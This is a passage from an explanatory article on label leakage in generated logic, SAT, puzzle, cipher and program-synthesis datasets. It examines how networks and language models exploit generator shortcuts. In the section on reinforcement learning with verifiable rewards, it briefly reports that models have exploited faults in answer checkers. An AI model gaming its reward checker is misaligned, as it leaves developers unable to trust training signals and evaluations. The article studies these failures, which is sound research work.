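Parity clauses have the highest distribution complexity, but they are also the easiest to solve with the right method. Suppose an odd number of literals are true in the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). With 1 for true and 0 for false, x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ is odd, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is even. Every clause gives such an equation. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,270 clauses almost always has enough equations to determine the planted assignment, and Gaussian elimination finds it in well under a second.

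Gaussian elimination doesn't contradict the lower bound, because it combines individual equations exactly and is not a statistical algorithm. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* notes that solving linear equations of this type is the only known problem on which statistical algorithms do drastically worse than other methods. An earlier version conjectured that, except for a narrow class of parity-like generators, the bound would hold for all efficient algorithms. Applebaum and Lovett disproved this with an algorithm that fixes the values of some variables and then applies elimination to the rest.

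To fix this, the paper replaces a small share of the clauses with random ones. A single wrong equation can spoil the result of elimination, and the random clauses leave the distribution complexity unchanged. The paper conjectures that with any fixed share of noise, every polynomial-time algorithm needs about n^(r/2) clauses.

But random clauses can invalidate the known answer. The planted assignment violates one in eight random three-literal clauses. If 5% of 4,270 clauses are random, it violates about 27 clauses, and the designer no longer knows whether the formula has a solution.

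To guarantee that the planted assignment satisfies the noise clauses too, a designer can draw them from 2-hidden clauses instead. Half of these have two agreeing literals and so give a wrong equation. With 5% noise, about 107 of the 4,270 equations are wrong. A solver that picks 1,000 equations at random gets only correct ones about once in 4 × 10¹² attempts, although better variants need fewer.

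If a stays at 0 and c drops to 0.95, the equation 3a − 3b + c = 1 forces a small bias in pairs, with b at about −0.017. This lowers the distribution complexity from 3 to 2, which suggests that the assignment is much less well hidden. But by the formula for belief propagation, a bias this small becomes usable only above 600 clauses per variable. For 1,000 variables, the bias in triples would probably reveal the assignment sooner, at very roughly 32 clauses per variable. Krzakala and colleagues studied mixtures of this type and reported that, in part of the range, these were the hardest satisfiable three-literal formulas they knew of.

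## Which learned solvers of logic problems relied on the generator instead of reasoning?

Leakage raises a network's score only if the network uses it. One sign that it does is a large drop in accuracy on problems of the same kind from another generator, because a rule of logic works equally well on both sets and a shortcut usually doesn't. Researchers have looked for such drops with simple deductions, SAT formulas and database queries. In some cases they could also remove a clue and retrain the network, or extract a solution from it.

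### Deductions sampled in two ways

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) built a class of deduction problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem consists of facts, if-then rules and a query, and the solver must say whether the query follows. Suppose Alice is tired, anyone tired is grumpy, and anyone grumpy and hungry is rude. Then "Alice is grumpy" follows, but "Alice is rude" doesn't, because nothing establishes that she is hungry. The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions. The *reasoning depth* of a provable query is the number of levels in its shallowest proof. For an unprovable query, it is how far back a solver has to search before every attempt at a proof fails.

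These problems are easy for a conventional program to solve. It starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions it has already established, and repeats this until nothing new appears. This method, called forward chaining, takes little computation and always gives the right answer, so researchers can use it to label the problems.

The network was BERT, a language model from 2018. Zhang and colleagues first checked that BERT can represent forward chaining by manually setting its parameters to carry out the method step by step. This version solved every problem up to depth 10, so if a trained BERT fails at depth 6, the cause is what it learned in training, not its size.

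Zhang and colleagues wrote two generators. The *rule-first* generator picks how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, draws the facts, rules and a query at random, and computes the label by forward chaining. The *label-first* generator sets each adjective to true or false and then draws facts and rules consistent with those values. Both can produce every SimpleLogic problem, but with different frequencies. Over 99.99% of all possible problems have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so drawing uniformly from them would not give a more neutral set. Anyone building a usable training set therefore has to choose which problems to favour.

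For each generator, Zhang and colleagues produced 80,000 problems at each depth from 0 to 6, set some aside for testing, and trained a separate BERT on the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by depth.

| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
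| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Each network was almost perfect on new problems from its own generator. The rule-first network scored only 57.3% on label-first problems of depth 6, where chance is 50%. The label-first network did badly on rule-first problems from depth 1 onwards, but its accuracy rose again from depth 2 to depth 6. Errors accumulate over a long deduction, so a solver that reasons imperfectly should do worse as depth increases. The rise suggests this network was relying on something other than reasoning.

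One possible clue is in how the label-first generator builds its rules. It arranges the adjectives in layers and gives each one above the bottom layer a rule whose conditions all have the same label as the conclusion. A solver needs to check only one of that rule's conditions to know the answer, whereas in rule-first problems it has to check them all. The generator also adds other rules, which make this clue less reliable, and the experiment doesn't show whether BERT used it.

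The rule-first network transferred much better. It was still right on 96.0% of label-first problems at depth 3, so it may have learned to make short deductions and used statistical clues for longer ones. It may also have used clues that both generators share.

Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT on a mixture of both kinds of SimpleLogic data. It scored at least 95.6% on new problems from the mixture at every depth. But when they changed the label-first generator slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy fell to 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6. Barket and colleagues similarly suspected that a network trained on mixed data for symbolic integration may just learn several sets of patterns.

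### The number of rules as a clue

Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A program that only counted the rules could answer "true" to every 80-rule problem and be right 92.7% of the time.

This is label leakage even though nobody planted an answer. The generator drew each problem without regard to the answer and then solved it exactly, which guarantees correct labels but doesn't stop simple features from predicting them. Zhang and colleagues argue that such clues are inherent in logical reasoning, because extra rules make a proof more likely under any generator. They find an upward trend in both label-first and uniformly drawn problems, but its shape differs. The trend's direction therefore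 comes from logic, but its exact percentages depend on the generator, so a network that has learned those percentages will misjudge problems from other generators.

To test whether BERT used this clue, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rule-first data, in which half the problems with any given number of rules are true. They generated ten times as many problems as they needed, then selected a set of the original size with the original spread of rule counts. Deleting surplus problems from the original data would have been easier, but it would have cut the 80-rule problems from 2,322 to 339 while leaving almost all of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules, so the network would have seen few problems with many rules. They balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the data. This took 20 hours on a 40-core machine, and balancing up to 110 rules would have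 taken more than 200 hours.

The results at depth 6, again in percent:

| Training data | Rule-first test | Balanced test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original network lost 7 points on the balanced test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole loss to its use of the rule count, which probably explains most of it. But the balanced test also contains far more false queries with many rules, and the network may have found these harder because it rarely saw them in training. In either case, a network that had learned forward chaining would not have lost any points.

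Training on balanced data raised accuracy on label-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the rule count had been interfering with what the network could learn. But it was not the main obstacle, because the network still scored 26 points lower on label-first data than on the kind of data it was trained on, compared with 38 points lower before balancing.

### What it costs to remove several clues

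The number of facts is a clue for the same reason as the number of rules. Rule length is a clue in the opposite direction, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues measure length as the average number of statements per rule, including the conclusion, and count each fact as a rule of length one.

The cost of balancing follows from how lopsided the labels are. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature are true, and p is more than half. Balancing them means keeping all the false ones, a share of 1 − p, and an equal number of true ones. Only 2(1 − p) of the problems survive, so to end up with as many as before, the generator has to produce

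1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. Zhang and colleagues calculate this factor for a growing combination of features:

| Problems with | Share true | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, the same average length and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

A factor of 55.6 means generating about 31 million problems instead of 560,000. At the speed of the balancing experiment, this would take about 110 hours, which is feasible for many research groups. But balancing all three features requires a factor of at least 55.6, and possibly more, because that figure covers one combination of values and others may be more lopsided. Every further clue also multiplies the number of problems that must be generated. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues together is computationally infeasible.

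That conclusion applies only to generating problems at random and discarding the surplus. A designer can also make problems in matched pairs. In the example above, replacing the fact "Alice is tired" with "Alice is hungry" makes "Alice is grumpy" unprovable. Both versions have the same number of facts and rules and the same rule lengths, so pairing balances all three clues without discarding any problems. Pairing doesn't remove clues that depend on which statements appear where.

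### Pairs of formulas that differ in one literal

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, on matched pairs. They note that it is easy to generate formulas whose labels can be predicted from crude statistics, and that a network trained on such formulas would be unlikely to work on others.

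Their generator adds random clauses one at a time, running an exact solver after each, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. It then makes a copy with one literal of the last clause negated. This copy is always satisfiable. The formula had at least one solution before the generator added the last clause, and every such solution must make all of that clause's literals false, since otherwise the formula would still be satisfiable. Negating any one of the literals therefore makes the clause true under these solutions.

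A formula with 40 variables has, on average, almost 200 clauses and roughly 800 literals, and the two formulas in a pair differ in the sign of only one literal. They have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same number of appearances of each variable. A rule that ignores signs must give both formulas the same answer, so it is right exactly half the time. Comparing plain and negated appearances hardly helps, because the counts differ between the two formulas for only one variable, and only by one. Selsam and colleagues also tried an LSTM, an older type of network designed for sequences, and could not get its accuracy above 50% even on the formulas it was trained on.

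NeuroSAT keeps a list of numbers, or *vector*, for every literal and every clause. In each round, it updates each clause's vector using the vectors of its literals, then updates each literal's vector using the vectors of the clauses that contain it. By design, reordering or renaming the parts of a formula does not change the result, so the network cannot use clause order to find the clause that decides the label. Pairing alone leaves that clue in place, because the deciding clause is always generated last.

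After training on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, NeuroSAT correctly labelled 85% of new 40-variable formulas, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues could also extract a solution for 70% of the satisfiable formulas by sorting the literals into two clusters according to their final vectors and using each cluster in turn to set the variables. NeuroSAT was trained only on labels, not solutions. Anyone can check a solution against the formula, so label leakage could not have produced these solutions.

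The network starts with "unsatisfiable" at low confidence and switches abruptly to "satisfiable" at high confidence, usually when a solution has formed in its vectors. If no solution forms, it stays with "unsatisfiable". On a test with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems, its accuracy figures imply that a "satisfiable" answer is right about 95% of the time and an "unsatisfiable" one about 78%.

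NeuroSAT also worked on formulas from other sources. Selsam and colleagues took graphs with ten vertices and translated questions about colourings, cliques and two similar problems into SAT. They kept the 4,888 satisfiable formulas, ran the network for 512 rounds instead of the 26 used in training, and extracted solutions for 85% of the formulas. Survey propagation, run without additional search, solved none. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables from its own generator, NeuroSAT solved under 10% in 26 rounds and 25% in about four times as many rounds.

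The graph formulas are small for exact solvers, and Selsam and colleagues describe NeuroSAT as far less reliable than the best of them. The test also left out unsatisfiable graph formulas, so it doesn't measure how often the network would misclassify one as satisfiable. But NeuroSAT found real solutions to problems that look quite different from its training formulas, which is much stronger evidence of search than a high score on new formulas from the same generator.

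### A network that learned to find contradictions

Selsam and colleagues then trained the same type of network on different data and called the result NeuroUNSAT. Every unsatisfiable formula in this data contains one of three small contradictions, which have between three and nine clauses. The smallest encodes the claim that two pigeons fit into a hole with room for one:

(x₁), (x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂).

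The satisfiable formulas contain the same clauses with one literal negated. For example, the last clause might be (not x₁ or x₂), which makes the three clauses satisfiable. Random clauses fill the rest of the formula.

NeuroUNSAT labelled every test formula correctly. When Selsam and colleagues clustered its literal vectors, the literals of the contradiction formed their own group 98% of the time, so the network had evidently learned to pick them out. The researchers say that, as far as they know, the network is only memorizing specific patterns, and that nothing indicates it has learned a general way to prove a formula unsatisfiable.

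The two formulas in each pair again differ in just one literal, so matched pairs can't prevent shortcuts on their own. It also matters whether a solver can tell where the deciding literal is. In NeuroSAT's data, it is in a random clause that looks like the other 200 or so. In NeuroUNSAT's data, it belongs to one of three fixed patterns. The smallest pattern is especially conspicuous because it includes a clause with a single literal, and the generator's random clauses always have at least two.

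NeuroUNSAT uses a shortcut only when it answers "satisfiable". Each of the three patterns it looks for is a contradiction, which proves that a formula is unsatisfiable however the formula was generated. When it finds none of them, it answers "satisfiable", but that inference works only on formulas from this generator. An unsatisfiable random formula of a few hundred variables near the critical density will rarely contain one of these patterns, so NeuroUNSAT would presumably call nearly all such formulas satisfiable.

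NeuroSAT also answers "unsatisfiable" by default, but every satisfiable formula has a solution that a better or longer search could find, so the default becomes more reliable as the search improves. By contrast, NeuroUNSAT could become perfect at recognizing its three contradictions without getting any better on formulas with larger ones.

Selsam and colleagues point out that if a formula has a small contradiction, knowing which few variables are involved can still speed up constructing a proof.

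### Formulas with all eight sign patterns

The solver-free generator of Gal and colleagues also builds a small contradiction into every unsatisfiable formula, a block of eight clauses that covers every sign pattern on three variables. We can infer from the published algorithm how conspicuous this block is, but that is not a test of a trained network.

A random formula with 200 variables and 852 clauses is close to the critical density. Its variables form 1,313,400 possible triples, so two given clauses use the same triple with probability 1/1,313,400. The formula has 362,526 pairs of clauses, so the expected number of pairs that share a triple is about 0.28. Roughly three quarters of such formulas contain no repeated triple, and only about one in 17,000 contains a triple shared by three clauses. An unsatisfiable formula from the generator contains a complete block, in which eight clauses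 share a triple. The expected number of complete blocks in a random formula is on the order of 10⁻²⁷.

In a small formula with 10 variables and 55 clauses, there are only 120 possible triples, so about 12 pairs of clauses will share one by chance. A network trained on formulas of this size therefore can't rely on repeated triples alone. But the complete block is still an almost perfect clue, because it occurs by chance in only about one in 100 million random formulas.

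The generator does avoid another clue, a bias in the signs of the literals that would reveal which formulas are satisfiable if only those had planted assignments. Gal and colleagues draw the filler clauses of their unsatisfiable formulas so that a hidden assignment satisfies all of them, and this assignment violates only one clause of the block. Both kinds of formula therefore contain traces of a planted assignment.

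Gal and colleagues tested their network on G4SATBench, a set of random formulas that an exact solver has labelled. A network that had learned only to look for the block would find none, answer "satisfiable" every time, and score 50% on a test with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. After training on 10,000 generated formulas, their network scored 64.0% on 200 formulas with 10 to 40 variables. This is about four standard deviations above chance, so the network had learned something that carries over to formulas without blocks. A version without a built-in signal for how badly its current guess violates the clauses scored 60.5%.

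The network may have used the block on generated formulas and weaker, more general clues on the others, so the score does not show that it ignored the block. Testing it on new generated formulas, with and without the block, would help to separate these possibilities.

Gal and colleagues also had the network propose an assignment for each formula. On the satisfiable formulas with 10 to 40 variables, its proposals satisfied 94.2% of the clauses. A random assignment satisfies 87.5% of three-literal clauses on average. Setting each variable to match whichever form, plain or negated, appears more often satisfies about 94% in a random formula near the critical density, by a rough calculation. The network receives the numbers of plain and negated appearances as input, so it could have got its result largely by comparing these counts. NLocalSAT, another network trained on the generated data, reached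 99.0% on satisfiable formulas with 40 to 200 variables, well above what such counting achieves.

For comparison, Gal and colleagues trained their own network on what they call generic data, in which satisfiable formulas come from naive planting and unsatisfiable ones consist of a contradiction and random filler. The network scored close to 50% on the solver-labelled test, however many training formulas it saw. They attribute this to the mismatch between the generic formulas and the benchmark. They had matched their own formulas, unlike the generic ones, to the benchmark in features such as the number of true literals in each clause under the hidden assignment.

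Label leakage is another possible explanation, which their experiment doesn't test. If only the satisfiable formulas lean towards a planted assignment, a program can count how often each variable appears plain and negated, square the difference, add up the squares, and answer "satisfiable" when the total is high. This would correctly label nearly 90% of formulas with 200 variables and about two thirds of those with 25, at the critical density and if the signs in the filler are random. A network that learned this rule would gain little from it on formulas without planted assignments.

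### Rewritten and simplified queries

Yehuda and colleagues trained a network on rewritten pairs of database queries to decide whether the first query's results are always a subset of the second's. For example, if the first query finds people with a sister who is a doctor and the second finds people with a sister, the answer is "yes".

Requiring each rewrite to preserve the label can create a clue. For example, merging two variables of the first query turns "people who employ someone who advises somebody" into "people who employ their own adviser", which can only remove results. If the answer was "yes" because the second query covered all the first query's results, it stays "yes". But a "no" could change to "yes" if the merge removes all the results that the second query missed. A generator can therefore apply this rewrite safely only to "yes" pairs. After several rounds, the first query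 in a "yes" pair will tend to have fewer variables, so counting them helps to predict the label.

A random split into training and test data would hide such a problem. If each seed produces a hundred pairs and 80% of all pairs go into the training set, each test pair has about 79 relatives from the same seed in the training set. The network can score well by matching test pairs to their relatives or by using the traces of the rewrites.

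The network was much less accurate on pairs from other sources, and Yehuda and colleagues conclude from this that common ways of generating data lead people to overestimate accuracy. The lack of variety among rewritten pairs may explain some of the drop. Even so, the score on new pairs from the same generator was a poor estimate of how well the network could decide the general question.

Query benchmarks can also overstate how much reasoning a problem requires. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links, for example from an actor to a film, and a query may ask for everything that a combination of links leads to. Benchmark designers hide some links, which a network has to predict to find the answers. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (2024) points out that many queries become simpler because some of the links they need are in the training data. In one example, a query nominally requires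 three predictions, but only one answer needs all three, and at least two others can be found with two.

A network that has memorized the training links can use them to turn a three-step problem into a shorter one. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* argues that this has probably inflated the published scores of the best systems. It introduces benchmarks whose queries do not become simpler when a solver knows the training links.

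## Has the same been found with visual puzzles, ciphers and language models?

Generated problems outside logic have also given their answers away, but the evidence varies in strength. It is strongest when a model answers correctly without the input it would need to work out the answer. A drop in accuracy after the generator changes is weaker evidence, because the new problems may be harder or less familiar. In other cases, the generator leaves a possible clue, but nobody has shown that a model uses it.

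### Picture puzzles with revealing options

RAVEN, published in 2019, is a large set of generated picture puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. Features such as shape, size and colour follow a rule along each row, and the solver picks the missing picture from eight options. Guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

The generator made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right one. If the right option is a medium grey triangle, the eight options might be:

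| Option | Size | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | medium | grey | triangle |
| B | medium | grey | square |
| C | medium | grey | circle |
| D | small | grey | triangle |
| E | large | grey | triangle |
| F | medium | white | triangle |
| G | medium | black | triangle |
| H | medium | dark grey | triangle |

Six options are medium, five are grey and six are triangles. Only option A is a medium grey triangle, so a solver can find the answer by choosing the most common size, colour and shape, without looking at the grid.

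Hu and colleagues trained neural networks on only the eight answer options from RAVEN puzzles, and the networks scored far above the 12.5% expected by chance. On I-RAVEN, their repaired version of the puzzles, the same kind of network scored at about chance. This is evidence of the strongest type, because the networks were never given the grid. A high score on RAVEN therefore can't show that a network used the grid, though these results don't prove that networks given the whole puzzle ignored it.

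I-RAVEN keeps the grids and replaces the wrong options. In the example, its generator would pick one wrong value for each feature, such as large, black and square, and offer all eight combinations of right and wrong values. Each value then appears in exactly four options, so a majority vote always ends in a tie.

Benny and colleagues made another repaired version, RAVEN-FAIR. Their generator starts with the right option and makes each new one by changing a feature of a randomly chosen existing option. On average, it derives about 2.6 of the seven wrong options directly from the right one, compared with all seven in RAVEN. A weak clue to the answer remains, because the average wrong option is the source of only about 0.6 others. The accuracy of networks that see only the options also falls most of the way to chance on this version.

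### Cipher keys made of text

A block cipher uses a secret key to turn a block of bits, the plaintext, into another block, the ciphertext. Researchers can produce any number of problems with known answers by choosing a key and encrypting a random plaintext. A network's task is then to recover the key from the two blocks.

*Deep Learning-Based Cryptanalysis of Lightweight Block Ciphers* (So, 2020) reported that a neural network could break the full versions of Simon32/64 and Speck32/64, two ciphers for small devices. Conventional attacks had succeeded only on versions with fewer rounds, the repeated scrambling steps of a cipher. But the paper's keys were limited to text made from 64 characters. Both ciphers have 64-bit keys, so each key was eight 8-bit characters. The restriction reduced the number of possible keys from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁴⁸ and made some key bits predictable.

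Chong and Salam (2021), in *Investigating Deep Learning Approaches on the Security Analysis of Cryptographic Algorithms*, note that the first bit of every character is always 0 and that the second is 1 with probability 0.828. A set consisting of the 52 English letters, the ten digits, the hyphen and the underscore would fit these figures. For that set, the bits have the following frequencies:

| Bit of each character | Characters with a 1 | Accuracy of always guessing the more common value |
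|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| 7 | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 51.6% | 51.6% |

A solver that ignores the plaintext and ciphertext and always guesses the more common value would get 63.5% of the key bits right. Replacing the hyphen and underscore with other characters that fit the 0.828 figure would keep this result between 62.7% and 64.8%.

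Chong and Salam applied So's method to two other ciphers, Simeck and Katan. For each cipher, their best network got 63.7% of the key bits right. Katan's design is completely different from Simeck's, so a network that had found a weakness in one would be unlikely to do equally well on the other. Chong and Salam conclude that the networks seem to have learned only how often each key bit is 1.

They also report that the networks did slightly better on most bits than guessing from the bit frequencies would, which could mean that the networks learned a little more. But the networks did no better on the last bit of each character, which is 1 about half the time, so predicting it would most require information from the ciphertext.

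Another of their figures makes the attack look more powerful than it probably is. Following So, they calculate how many plaintext–ciphertext pairs an attacker needs if the network predicts a key bit from each pair and the attacker takes the majority prediction. For the third key bit of Simeck, they get 214 pairs for 99% certainty.

This figure corresponds to an accuracy of about 58% per guess, the same as the table gives for always guessing 1. The calculation treats the guesses as independent, but a network that always guesses 1 will be wrong all 214 times whenever the bit is 0. The majority vote is then right only 58% of the time, however many pairs the attacker collects.

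Tests with random keys remove the clue. Chong and Salam trained networks to tell which of two random keys had encrypted a block with Speck, a cipher that has 22 rounds in its full version. The networks were right at least 97% of the time after two rounds but only about 50% of the time after three.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Cryptanalysis of Lightweight Block Ciphers Revisited*, also used random key bits and left only a few of them unknown. On Speck, their network got 53% to 54% of the bits right when four were unknown and about 51% when six were. The first result may reflect a small real signal, but an attacker could find four unknown bits by trying all 16 possibilities.

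Networks beat chance at recovering random keys for S-DES, a teaching cipher with eight-bit blocks and ten-bit keys. Kim and colleagues report accuracies of 59% to 87% for individual key bits. Chong and Salam trained a network that picked the exact key out of 1,024 possible keys in 21.6% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

The key alphabet can't explain these results, but memorization may explain the second one, which would make it a case of contamination rather than leakage. S-DES has only 262,144 combinations of plaintext and key. Chong and Salam trained on 160,000 random examples, so about 46% of their test examples should also have appeared in training. By a rough calculation, a lookup table that returned a key seen in training with the same plaintext and ciphertext would be right about 21% of the time.

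Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, offer a reason why neural networks succeed on ciphers cut to a few rounds but fail on full ones. In a full cipher, each output bit depends on all the input bits in a way that looks random, and known values of a random function reveal nothing about its other values. After only a few rounds, an output bit may depend on just a small part of the input.

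They tested this on two rounds of a reduced version of AES, the standard cipher. After two rounds, each output bit depends on 12 of the 48 input bits, and a network trained on about 17 million examples predicted one of the output bits with 99.6% accuracy. They estimate that a network would need about 2⁶⁴ examples to reach 95% on two rounds of full-size AES. Their general claim is a conjecture that they tested only on small functions, but it makes it less plausible that So's method could break a full cipher.

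None of these researchers trained a network on text keys with the ciphertext removed, as Hu and colleagues did with the RAVEN grids. The evidence is still strong, because guessing from the key alphabet alone gives almost the same accuracy as the networks, and their success on modern ciphers almost disappears when the keys are random.

### Programs learned from synthetic examples

In program synthesis, a solver sees pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write a program that turns each input into its output. Researchers can generate such problems by writing a random program and running it on random inputs. This is a form of planting, because the random program is the answer. Karel is a common test language, and its programs move a robot around a grid with walls and markers.

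Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, examined how the choice of random programs and grids affects what a network learns. They listed features that might matter ("salient variables"), such as program length, and generated grids that covered the range of these features as evenly as possible. A network trained on the usual Karel data did worse on the new grids. Shin and colleagues investigated this drop with narrower test sets that fixed features such as the share of cells with walls.

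*Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) compares the original training method with two alternatives. One uses evenly spread features, and the other is the paper's own adversarial method, which creates training data by evolution. On one Karel test, the networks solved these shares of the problems:

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 21.5% |
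| Evenly spread features | 59.0% |
| Adversarial method | 58.2% |

On the original Karel test set, the two alternatives solved 60.7% and 62.6%, so they did about equally well on both tests. The original network's low score shows that its success depended on the generator, but it does not show that the generator leaked answers. A network trained on few crowded grids, for instance, may fail on them even if its training data contained no clues to the right program.

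Leakage is more likely in DeepCoder, a language for processing lists of numbers. *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* notes that the valid inputs in DeepCoder depend strongly on the program, while any Karel program can run on any valid grid. Suppose no number may exceed 255. A sorting program can then take inputs up to 255, but a squaring program can only take inputs up to 15. A solver could guess from small inputs that the program squares them, without comparing inputs and outputs. The paper treats this dependence only as an obstacle to spreading the inputs evenly, and its experiments don't show whether networks use it as a clue.

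### Graph questions for language models

Language models can also pick up simple rules that happen to work on generated problems. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published NLGraph, a set of graph problems written in ordinary language. In one task, the model is given a list of a graph's edges and must decide whether a path connects two given vertices.

In a sparse random graph, a vertex that appears in many edges usually belongs to the largest connected part, while one that appears in few edges is more likely to be cut off from it. A model can therefore do better than chance by counting how often the two vertices appear in the text, without looking for a path between them.

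Wang and colleagues tested this with graphs where the rule fails. In a chain of ten vertices, a path connects the two ends, but each end appears in only one edge. In two separate cliques of five vertices each, every vertex appears in four edges, but no path connects the cliques. The language models of the time did much worse on these graphs than on ordinary random ones.

This result comes from changing the generator, and it is stronger evidence than a general drop in accuracy because the new graphs were designed to break a particular rule. But it doesn't show that the models counted vertices, since long chains may be hard for other reasons. The models had not been trained on NLGraph, so they probably had such a rule already, and using it raised their scores on the graphs that the test's generator produced. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current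 ones.

### Language models trained on generated puzzles

Developers now use generated puzzles to train language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model answers a puzzle, a program checks the answer, and training makes answers that pass more likely. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct deduction. If 70% of the answers to a yes-or-no puzzle are "yes", a model that can't solve it gets a reward 70% of the time by always answering "yes", but only 50% of the time by guessing at random. Training would push such a model towards the common answer.

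No clear case is known of a language model trained this way relying on leakage from a puzzle generator. Models have reportedly exploited faults in the answer checker, but that is not leakage. Leakage in these training collections is so far only suspected.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 puzzle generators with answer checkers. They stress that the generators never produce the same puzzle twice, which prevents contamination but not leakage. Their design rules call for large solution spaces, to reward general strategies and make it harder to earn rewards by unintended means.

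A large range of possible answers makes guessing harder, but some answers can still be much more common than others. *RESYN*, by He, Weir and colleagues (2026), describes a collection of puzzles called ReSyn. In one of them, the solver has to find the lowest total for a path across a grid of random numbers from 1 to 9. In the easiest version, the grid is three by three and the path runs from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The total can be anything from 5 to 45, but by a rough estimate, always giving the most common total would be right about 8% of the time, compared with about 2% for picking a number from that range at random.

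ReSyn's generators need more checking because a language model wrote them. For each of about 100 topics, He and colleagues asked the model for eight puzzle generators, and 418 generators passed all their filters. One filter uses the language model to check individual questions for clarity and for logical loopholes that would let a solver bypass the intended reasoning. This check could catch a puzzle that states its own answer, but it would probably miss an uneven spread of answers, which shows up only across many puzzles.

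Another filter discards generators whose difficulty setting has no clear effect. The language model attempts puzzles at five levels, and its success rate has to fall significantly as the level rises. This could remove a generator with an obvious shortcut, since a shortcut often works equally well at every level. But the filter could miss a shortcut that the model doesn't find, because the model has not trained on that generator. It may do worse at higher levels because it is solving the puzzles without the shortcut, while a model that trains on thousands of them might later learn it.

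A model's performance on other tests after training is some evidence against shortcuts. He and colleagues trained a language model with seven billion parameters on 16,000 ReSyn puzzles, then tested it on the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the AIME mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
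| BIG-Bench Hard | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The mathematics results are the most informative because people wrote the problems, and an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so learning which answers are common in ReSyn would hardly help. BIG-Bench Hard is a less independent test, because some of ReSyn's topics came from that benchmark's tasks.

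He and colleagues report that always giving the most common answer to each task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard scores 13.1%. The model scored below this before training and only 1.2 points above it afterwards, so the rise in its average score could largely reflect better guessing. The results for individual tasks are more encouraging, because the model did significantly better than the most common answer on seven of the 23 tasks after training, up from three before.

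Stojanovski and colleagues found that training on one type of puzzle often helps with others. After training on algorithmic puzzles, a model with three billion parameters improved from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% on geometry. A shortcut that worked for only one generator could not produce such gains, but a habit that helps with many types of puzzle, such as giving answers in the expected form, might explain part of them.

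They also trained two models on the library's mathematics puzzles and tested them on the competition problems in MATH. One improved by 9.7 points and the other by 1.1. These gains show that the models learned something useful outside the library, but they don't show how much of the improvement on the training puzzles came from the same skills. A model can learn to reason better and still use a shortcut where one is available, as BERT may have done on the longer SimpleLogic deductions.

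Using many generators may make shortcuts less attractive, because each one works on a smaller share of the training puzzles. He and colleagues varied the number of generators while keeping the total at about 16,000 puzzles:

| Generators | Puzzles from each | Score on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2% |

The largest number of generators gave the best result, but 25 generators did slightly better than 100. He and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety of tasks. Their experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of fewer shortcuts, because a model that trains on 400 generators both practises more skills and sees fewer puzzles with any one generator's regularities.

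## Is leakage unavoidable when labelled instances must be cheap to make?

Most of the clues described so far came from particular design choices, so another generator could avoid them. Yehuda and colleagues argue that no design is good enough for NP-hard problems, a large group that includes SAT. They prove that if a generator is fast and always labels its instances correctly, then determining those labels is easier than solving the original problem. The proof is short and mostly sound, but an easier task does not necessarily mean that the instances give away their labels.

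### Random bits as evidence for the label

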